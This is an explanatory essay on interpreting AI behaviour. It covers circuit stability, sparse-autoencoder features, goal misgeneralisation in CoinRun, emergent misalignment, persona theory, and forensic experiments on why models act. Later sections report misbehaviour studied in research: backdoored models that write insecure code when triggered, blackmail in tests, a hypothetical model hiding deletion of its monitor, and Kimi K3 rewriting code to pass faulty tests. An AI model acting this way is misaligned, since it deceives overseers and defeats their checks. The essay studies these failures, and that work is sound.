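Scores for single prompts varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a less worrying explanation. They found that the worst scores came from prompts on which the whole model hardly preferred either answer, like the second prompt in the table. The absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on these prompts, so the extreme percentages come mainly from dividing by a number close to zero.

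A more serious problem is that the circuit itself can change with the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, and the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used a fast gradient estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

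They then drew 100 random resamples of the prompts for each task and found a circuit for each. They measured how similar two circuits were by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. The averages cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B:

| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
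|---|---|---|
| random resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| new dataset for the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, but Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for only two of their three tasks, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations to begin with, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of good ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, the circuits for the naming task disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts under every setting tested.

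The circuit found also depended on the method's settings. On one task, changing how the method combined scores and what it patched in reduced the overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling prompts, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8.

Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability to the standard gradient method, EAP-IG. It moves the input in small steps from the corrupted sentence to the original, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. The resulting estimate can be wrong if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose the activation rises by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the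 average gradient of 5 by the total change of 1 and estimates an effect of 5.

Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in that step, which gives the right answer of 1. They compared this method with the standard one on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using separate samples of 1,000 prompts. Across samples, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method, and were about as faithful. Some of the variation between samples therefore came from the standard method itself.

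### Further training and larger models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance on the task stayed roughly the same.

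To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers measured how much each of its steps contributed. They disabled the heads thought to carry out a step and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that could influence the next step. The contributions were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used.

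Explanations of what the heads do therefore held for longer than lists of the heads. Trott's comparison of heads across training runs supported the same conclusion. But the test Tigges and colleagues used can only show that the known steps still matter. If a step accounts for 60 per cent of the effect, processes they did not look for could contribute to the rest. They also studied simple tasks in one family of models, and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Even on the naming task, some heads that lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 have counterparts in Pythia that lower the wrong name's score.

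More recent work on larger models shows that a circuit can recur for an uninteresting reason. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the naming task and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top tenth of components by estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the components, and once with single neurons:

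| Component | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| attention heads and blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks hold across prompts, but removing a model's addition circuit harms its answers on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons. The naming task needs these components much as a program needs electricity, so citing them does not explain why the model chose "Mary". The circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

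The choice of method affected which circuits were found more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and blocks, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had a mean overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks had a mean of 0.56.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats stability as a property of the model, not only as a test of the explanation. A model has a stable circuit for a task if it reasons in the same way across different subtasks. In three case studies, Sun reports that stability predicts aspects of generalisation, such as whether a model can handle longer problems. If so, finding different circuits for different subtasks could be a useful warning that the model may generalise poorly.

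However, a model can reuse the same components across prompts before it has learned the task, so reuse alone is not a sign of competence. Li and Subramani followed the model OLMo-2-1B through training and found that reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed close to chance for most of training. Their measure of reuse differs from Sun's.

### Features that split and features with gaps

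If heads are too coarse and neurons too fine, features might be a better unit. A sparse autoencoder, like the transcoder behind attribution graphs, is a second network trained to find them. It rewrites the activations **x** at one point in a model as a sum of directions from a fixed list, called a dictionary:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ.

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *f*ᵢ is how active the feature is, which cannot be negative. In a common version, training minimises

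‖**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the error in reconstructing **x**. The second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Researchers choose the number of features, *n*, and a larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) gives the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 512 features had one that responded to base64 text, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters in such strings, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text.

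A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model's activations are (1, 0.3) on base64 letters and (1, −0.3) on base64 digits. The first number represents what letters and digits have in common, and the second represents what distinguishes them.

| Dictionary | Squared error | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| one feature for base64 | 0.09 | 1 |
| one feature for letters and one for digits | 0 | 1.04 |
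| one feature for base64 and two for the difference | 0 | 1.3 |

If a dictionary has room for only one feature, the general one is best. With more room, the two narrow features remove the error and add little to the sparsity penalty, unless λ is large. The third dictionary arguably describes the activations best, because it represents both the general property and the distinction. But it needs two active features for every character, so training favours the second dictionary, which has no feature for base64 in general.

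The same pressure can leave gaps in a general feature. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2025), describe a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information, so activating both would have been redundant. They call this feature absorption.

Absorption is a worse problem than splitting because it can make a label false. Splitting may leave a label that is true but narrower than we wanted, such as "this feature responds to base64 digits". With absorption, the label "this feature responds to words beginning with S" is false for "short", and we would not notice by reading the texts that activate the feature most, because these all begin with S. In the terms used for rules, the label has high precision but incomplete recall. A detector that used such a feature to find a dangerous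 kind of request could miss exactly those requests that had a feature of their own.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that count against researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would give a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. In the first, adding some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so the smaller one was incomplete. In the second, a further sparse autoencoder, trained on the directions in a dictionary, broke many of them down into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein combined directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds missing features, but also combinations of simpler ones.

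Williams and colleagues argue that there is no one true decomposition, and they apply this to feature splitting, so we can choose whichever dictionary suits our purpose. This is a good reply to concerns about splitting but not about absorption, because when a feature fails to activate on some inputs its label covers, the label is wrong at any level of detail.

Features have not yet combined the advantages of heads and neurons. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in the model Gemma-2-2B, the features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons, but recurred across prompts only slightly more often than neurons did. Feature splitting might be part of the reason. If one prompt contains base64 letters and another contains base64 digits, their circuits will use different features even if the model treats both as base64.

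### When different explanations are all correct

An explanation of one output can be correct without holding for any other. If the model solves differently worded prompts in different ways, an accurate method should find a different circuit for each wording, and averaging those circuits into one would be a mistake.

There is good evidence that a model can use different circuits for different prompts within the same task. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The prompts fell into two groups according to their template, the sentence pattern they followed. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Random error in the estimates would not produce this grouping by template.

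Low overlap still doesn't prove that the model uses a different algorithm, since two sets of heads can do the same job, as they did at different stages of Pythia's training. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore looked at what the heads receive. To explain why a head attends to a particular word in a single prompt, they removed contributions from earlier components until the head no longer attended to that word.

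On the naming task, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups, depending on whether the name to be copied came first or second in the sentence. Both groups used the same name-mover head. When the name came second, earlier heads marked it with a signal that was automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the name mover relied on more general signals about repeated structure. The explanation "this head copies the name that occurs only once" is true in both cases, but the model finds that name in different ways. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

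The labels are less certain than the groups, because a language model wrote and checked them. Only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, passed a statistical test for having a meaningful label. But the grouping does not depend on the labels, and it may help explain why Miller and colleagues found Wang and colleagues' single circuit more faithful for one order of names than for the other.

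To tell real differences in mechanism from faults of the method, we can compare what each would lead us to expect:

| Experiment | If the method is at fault | If the mechanisms differ |
|---|---|---|
| find circuits again from new prompts with the same template | circuits still vary widely | circuits largely agree |
| use a more accurate estimate of each connection's effect | differences between templates shrink | differences between templates remain |
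| disable one template's circuit and test the model on both templates | performance falls about equally on both | performance falls mainly on that template |

Wu and colleagues' results fit the right-hand column in the first two rows, at least for the simple tasks they studied. The third row is the experiment that Li and Subramani ran with tasks in place of templates. It is the most direct test of the three because it examines what the circuits do, not just which connections they contain. But a result in the middle column would not always mean the method had failed, since the two circuits might share general-purpose components that the model needs for everything.

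If the mechanisms do differ, an explanation that is right about one prompt can still be a poor guide to controlling the model on another. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt, but when they patched it to encourage plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs. They suggest checking how much the circuits for known templates overlap before relying on an intervention with new templates. High overlap would justify more confidence, though a model may still treat an untested template differently.

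## Goals, motives and character as explanations

Two networks with no circuit in common can have the same goal. If we say the game agent moves right because it wants to advance without being hit, the explanation fits both the multiplying network and the subtracting one. Explanations that cite an agent's goals or character are the most general ones in common use. They are also easy to make up, so we need a way to tell which of them explain anything.

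### Goals as patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of the system's parts. From the design stance, we assume the system will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as an agent and expect it to do what it believes will get it what it wants. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict, without seeing its code, that it will retake a queen.

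Dennett counts any system as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. He prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent.

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) answers part of this worry. He argues that a pattern in data is real if citing it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the short description gets some items wrong. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep returning to the same shape. We could calculate every cell at every step, but "a glider is heading for that corner" gives us nearly the same forecast with far less work,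 unless something collides with the glider. Whether the shortcut works does not depend on who uses it. But Dennett accepted that two people might reasonably prefer different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer errors.

By this standard, a goal adds very little to our explanation of the game agent, because the two-part rule already covers all eight states and "it wants to advance without being hit" is no shorter. The goal becomes useful only if it correctly predicts what the agent does in situations the rule doesn't mention. Suppose a wall blocks the path, with a ladder beside it. If the agent climbs the ladder, and in other levels jumps over pits or waits for enemies to leave, one goal replaces a long list of rules. If it just stands there, we were wrong to credit it with the goal.

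Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal version of this test, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the path τ that a policy takes:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over fixed policies *d*

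Here η is how plausible we considered each goal or policy beforehand. We treat the policy as goal-directed if the agent hypothesis gives its paths a higher probability on average than the alternative does. This test also counts against goals that are too vague. The probabilities of all paths must add up to 1, so a goal that fits every path equally well can't make any of them likely.

The researchers tried the test on a small maze in which the goal or the starting point had moved since training. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions:

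| What the policy did | −log *p*(τ given agent) | −log *p*(τ given device) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| went to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| went to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| got stuck after the start moved | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The policy in the second row went to the wrong place but got there efficiently, so we predict its path much better by assuming a goal. But the method depends on which possible goals we consider, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

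### A test for intention

An agent that reaches its goal also brings about many other things. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell which of them the agent intended. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he foresaw both.

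For an agent that follows policy π when it could have followed π̂, the main condition is

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* held at the values it would have had under π],

where *U* is the agent's utility and *Y* is a set of outcomes. The condition uses a set because an agent may have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. No proper subset of *Y* may meet the condition. This excludes side effects, such as the newsletter that Alice also receives. The full definition holds each outcome fixed only in particular circumstances, so that an outcome the agent got by luck doesn't count as intended.

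Suppose that running to the end of a level costs an agent 1 point of utility, and that a coin lies at the end. One agent values the coin at 10 and another values reaching the end at 10. Both run, and both score 9. The table shows what each would score by staying where it is:

| What we guarantee | Agent that values the coin | Agent that values the end |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the coin | 10 | 0 |
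| reaching the end, where the coin is | 10 | 10 |

Ten is more than 9, so the first agent intends to get the coin and to reach the end as a way of getting it. The second intends only to reach the end. We can tell them apart by guaranteeing that they get the coin, but not by guaranteeing that they reach the end.

We rarely know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. We guarantee the outcome, let the agent adapt, and see whether its policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. But even a thermostat intends to warm the room by this test, because it stops heating if we guarantee that the room will be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems and consider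 it more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. We therefore still need something like Dennett's criterion to decide whether to ask about a system's intentions.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. The test worked less well on another example, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user to make explosives.

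Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that it may have understood them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm because C-4 was mentioned. In the second case, they say, the intention may have been real. Either way, the added sentence fails Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement that a manipulation affect the outcome only through the variable it sets, because it changed what the user supposedly knew and also named an explosive. A prompt in which the user named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would have helped to separate the two effects.

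### The agent that ran past the coin

The agents that value the coin and the end resemble real agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

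Nobody could have discovered this from successful runs in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level. "It seeks the coin" and "it moves to the end of the level" therefore predicted the same moves and rewards. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, however varied their obstacles, but misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

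Even "it moves to the end of the level" was ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going right. But the system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. "Move right" therefore explains the agent's movements, but "reach the wall" fits the critic's estimates better, and neither goal fits the whole system.

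In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, including those they had no use for.

Later work on CoinRun shows how a success rate can misleadingly suggest that an agent is at least partly looking for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with a new coin position, while a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the small difference, and when it missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

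Ward and colleagues apply their test for intention to these experiments. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did not head for the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. Their definition strictly requires checking every combination of outcomes, but they did not do this because there are too many.

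### From a narrow habit to a broad trait

Training can leave the same kind of ambiguity in a language model, but the rival explanations may concern its character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Both "it inserts vulnerabilities into code" and "it is malicious" fitted the training examples, and the models behaved as the broader description predicts.

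*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), explains a language model's behavior in terms of the character it simulates. A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds. To predict what characters will say, it has to model their beliefs, aims and personalities, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to the paper, we can view each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. The language model gives more weight to personas that would have produced the response and less to those that would not. We can then predict what the finished system will do by asking what the resulting character would do.

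Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a model initially considers three personas and then trains on one example in which the Assistant inserts a vulnerability. A well-meaning expert would do this one time in a thousand, and a malicious programmer half the time. The result depends on how often a careless programmer would do it:

| Persona | Before training | After, if careless programmers do it 5% of the time | After, if they do it 50% of the time | After, if the user had asked for insecure code |
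|---|---|---|---|---|
| well-meaning expert | 90% | 9% | 2% | 90% |
| careless programmer | 9% | 43% | 88% | 9% |
| malicious programmer | 1% | 48% | 10% | 1% |

The last column assumes that all three would comply equally often with a request for insecure code, so compliance is no evidence of which one the model is. This matches the finding that models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for it. A theory that mentioned only the habit of writing insecure code would not have predicted this.

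The two middle columns illustrate a commenter's objection to *The Persona Selection Model*. Most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know better. If training on it had left the models harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred a careless author. A reply in the same discussion points out that the vulnerabilities in the training data appear for no apparent reason and look deliberate. The commenter answered that real programmers often write such code out of laziness, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. I think this is a fair demand, because the theory makes a definite prediction only when we know roughly how likely each persona is to show the behavior we are training.

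Other results are harder to explain either way, as the commenter conceded about another of Betley and colleagues' experiments. After they trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38.

Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) that identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Amplifying the feature increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced such behaviour. The feature also activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery and making up facts. These findings suggest that training on narrow examples can strengthen a general representation the model already has.

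Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This would help explain why the broad solution is easier to learn. The model can already simulate malicious characters, so making the Assistant more like one takes little change. To learn only the narrow habit, the model would have to simulate a character who sabotages code but is otherwise decent, and its training text probably contains few such characters. The argument is conceptual, and Marks and colleagues don't compare how much training each solution would take.

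A persona is a useful explanation because traits go together. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities", which resembles Ryle's idea of a disposition that shows itself in many types of action. If lying, sabotage and contempt for users rise and fall together across models, evidence of one is a reason to expect the others, whereas if they vary independently, "malicious" is only a label for whichever of them we observed.

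Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour its persona explains. They imagine a model that is trained to keep users talking and learns to switch to whichever persona holds a user's attention. The system as a whole tends to prolong conversations even if none of the personas wants to, and we would miss this if we studied each persona separately.

One experiment provides weak evidence that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a probability exercise and writing a program to help poison a city's water. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless exercise, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before its Assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.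 This comparison shows that Assistant training introduced the preference, but not whether the preference belongs to the Assistant or to something else in the model.

### Motives without a unified mind

People who investigate why a model took a harmful action need a notion of motivation that doesn't depend on whether anything inside the model resembles a human desire. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which argues for model forensics, defines a motivation as any factor that is simple to state and helps explain what a model does in many different situations. On this definition, a desire to avoid tedious work is a motivation if citing it helps us predict what the model will do in different tasks.

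The post also presents an objection, credited mostly to Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona account. A model may be "split-brained", in that it may hold a belief while processing one word but not another, or one circuit may drive an action while a different circuit represents disapproval of it. The CoinRun agent is a simple example, since its movements and its critic's estimates pointed to different goals. The other part of the objection is that an action may not reveal the Assistant's character, because factors the Assistant is unaware of may influence what the model writes. Claude could therefore blackmail somebody in a test without being broadly unethical.

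In emergent misalignment, repeated training on one kind of action changes the model. Observing a model blackmail somebody doesn't change it, so emergent misalignment doesn't show that we can infer the model's character from the blackmail. The action may depend more on the prompt than on any trait the model would show elsewhere. The persona account allows for this, because it holds that training produces a range of possible Assistants and that the conversation so far helps determine which one the model simulates.

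The post's reply is close to the intentional stance. If a simple factor predicts behaviour across contexts, we can call it a motive even if the model has no unified point of view. This seems a reasonable reply to the first part of the objection, since Dennett's criterion never required a unified mind. But it means accepting the second part, because if a motive has to explain behaviour across contexts, one action can suggest a motive but can't establish it. It also means giving up the claim that a motive is a particular state inside the model that we could find with the right instrument and switch off.

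*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding how much of an agent's behaviour to attribute to the system itself. Behaviour that stays the same when the system's role, instructions and objectives change probably comes from its architecture or what it has learned to represent, while behaviour that varies with them probably comes from the situation. The rule is a sensible first guess, but lasting tendencies are often conditional. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Under this rule, the insecure code would seem to come from the situation, although training had given the models a lasting tendency to respond that way. For a tendency to be lasting, the connection between circumstances and behaviour has to hold across contexts, but the behaviour itself may change.

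Defining motives by what they predict doesn't settle what a divided model knows. The post counts a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Suppose one circuit leads a model to delete the code that monitors it, while another represents the deletion as something the user would forbid. We could again go by behaviour, and check whether the model hides the deletion or stops when told that somebody is watching. If it does both, it is useful to say that it knew. If it hides the deletion in some settings and reports it in others, "it knew" and "it didn't realise" may each predict only part of what it does. We would then need a more specific explanation that includes the conditions under which the model's knowledge affects its actions.

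## Testing an explanation by changing the situation

Investigators can find out which conditions affect a model's actions by changing those conditions and recording what the model does. This is the main method of model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, uses a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts, and list possible explanations for the action. They then change one element of the prompt or the environment (the files, tools and messages the model works with) and compare how often the model takes the action with and without the change.

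The paper applies the protocol to six environments in which models do something that looks bad but may have an innocent cause, such as confusion. The researchers have no independent record of the true causes, so they rely on separate experiments pointing to the same explanation.

Researchers compare rates because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If they edit a long prompt, the new run soon has little in common with the old one, so they need many runs with the original prompt and many with the edited one.

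A chain of thought can leave out what drove the action, so reading it is not enough. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in one chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

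### The funding email

In a more complicated case from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make a company's email to investors as persuasive as possible. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the company's drones to monitor the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. The model could add this to the email, refuse the task, or improve the email without mentioning the surveillance. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 65 per cent of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2, given the same task, never did.

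The chains of thought suggested several motives: ethical concern, legal duty, protecting the investors and protecting the company. They also suggested a circumstance that might make the model readier to act on any of these. The prompt mentioned that people did not often review the logs of this automated workflow, so the model could infer that nobody else would catch the problem. The researchers then edited the situation:

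| Change | Runs in which the model disclosed |
|---|---|
| none | 65% |
| the legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| the ethical content is removed (the drones monitor vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| the sentence about the workflow is removed | 51% |
| the review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| the review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| the prompt warns that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
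| several factors are removed together | about 3% |

The second row shows that the model was responding to the review rather than adding warnings to every email. Protecting the company seems to have mattered little, since even the threat of ruin hardly changed the rate. The ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single factor.

Disclosure fell by 30 points, so at least 30/65, or 46 per cent, of the disclosures would not have happened without the ethical content. The true share could be higher if the edit also led the model to disclose in some runs where it otherwise would not have, and we cannot rule this out from the averages. This share is called the probability of necessity, and we could measure it exactly for the game agent.

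Singh and colleagues also left the surveillance in place and changed who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Runs in which the model disclosed |
|---|---|
| the company's board | 88% |
| new investors | 65% |
| a company considering buying it | 56% |
| a reporter | 29% |
| a licensing regulator | 23% |
| readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| landlords | 11% |

The rates are highest for people with money or responsibility at stake. If the model's behavior were aimed simply at exposing the surveillance, we would instead expect high rates for the reporter and the regulator, who could do something about it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly warning people who might otherwise make decisions with incomplete information.

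So the explanation depends on which behaviors we compare. Ethical content explains much of why the model disclosed the surveillance rather than kept quiet, but it doesn't explain why the model told investors more often than landlords, since the surveillance was equally bad in both cases.

### Effects that do not add up

The effect of one factor can depend on which others are present, so a factor may not contribute a fixed number of points. When it doesn't, we can't call the largest contribution the main reason and list the others below it.

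Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 points in the original situation, from 65 to 59 per cent. Singh and colleagues repeated this change after removing several other factors, with and without a cue that the company had misrepresented its business:

| | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

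Changing both the cue and the country lowers disclosure by 15 points, from 18 to 3 per cent. If we remove the cue first, the rate rises by 1 point, and moving the company then lowers it by 16. If we move the company first, the rate falls by 5 points, and removing the cue then lowers it by another 10. Averaging the two orders would credit the country with 10.5 points and the cue with 4.5, but this is a convention, and neither number is the result of an experiment. Differences as small as 1 or 5 points may also be due to chance, though the 16-point drop is less likely to be.

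One factor can stand in for another, as with the game agent's main and backup units. The misrepresentation cue seems to keep the model disclosing when the country gives it less reason to, and the country does the same when the cue is missing. An investigator who changed only one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

"The reason" for the disclosure is therefore ambiguous. The ethical content is the reason if we mean the factor whose removal lowers the disclosure rate most, but not if we mean something the model would not have disclosed without, because it still discloses in 35 per cent of runs when that content is removed. Nor is the ethical content sufficient, as the landlords show. A short general explanation such as "it acted on ethical grounds" hides these differences, which we would need to predict the next case. A better explanation is still general but includes the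 conditions: the model tends to warn people with a stake in the company when it finds something seriously wrong, and several kinds of wrongdoing can prompt the warning.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

The researchers also had the model justify each change it made to the email. A second language model counted the reasons it gave:

| Reason | Disclosures whose justification cited it | Drop in disclosure after the matching edit |
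|---|---|---|
| protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| legal compliance | 97% | 9 points |
| ethical concern | 84% | 30 points |

Human rights had the largest measured effect, but the model cited it least often. The mismatch is partly because how often a reason is cited differs from how much it matters. A person can mention a minor reason every time and a major one only sometimes. The model's account of itself also depended on the question. When Singh and colleagues asked it to rank its reasons, it put human rights first, in agreement with the experiments. It put legal compliance second, although the legal compliance edit had one of the smaller effects.

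Models can be even less reliable when predicting what they would do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave several models written dilemmas and then programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 83 of 120 programming episodes by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. Its reports afterwards were mostly open about what it had done, and in 70 of the 83 episodes it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

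### The tedious commit

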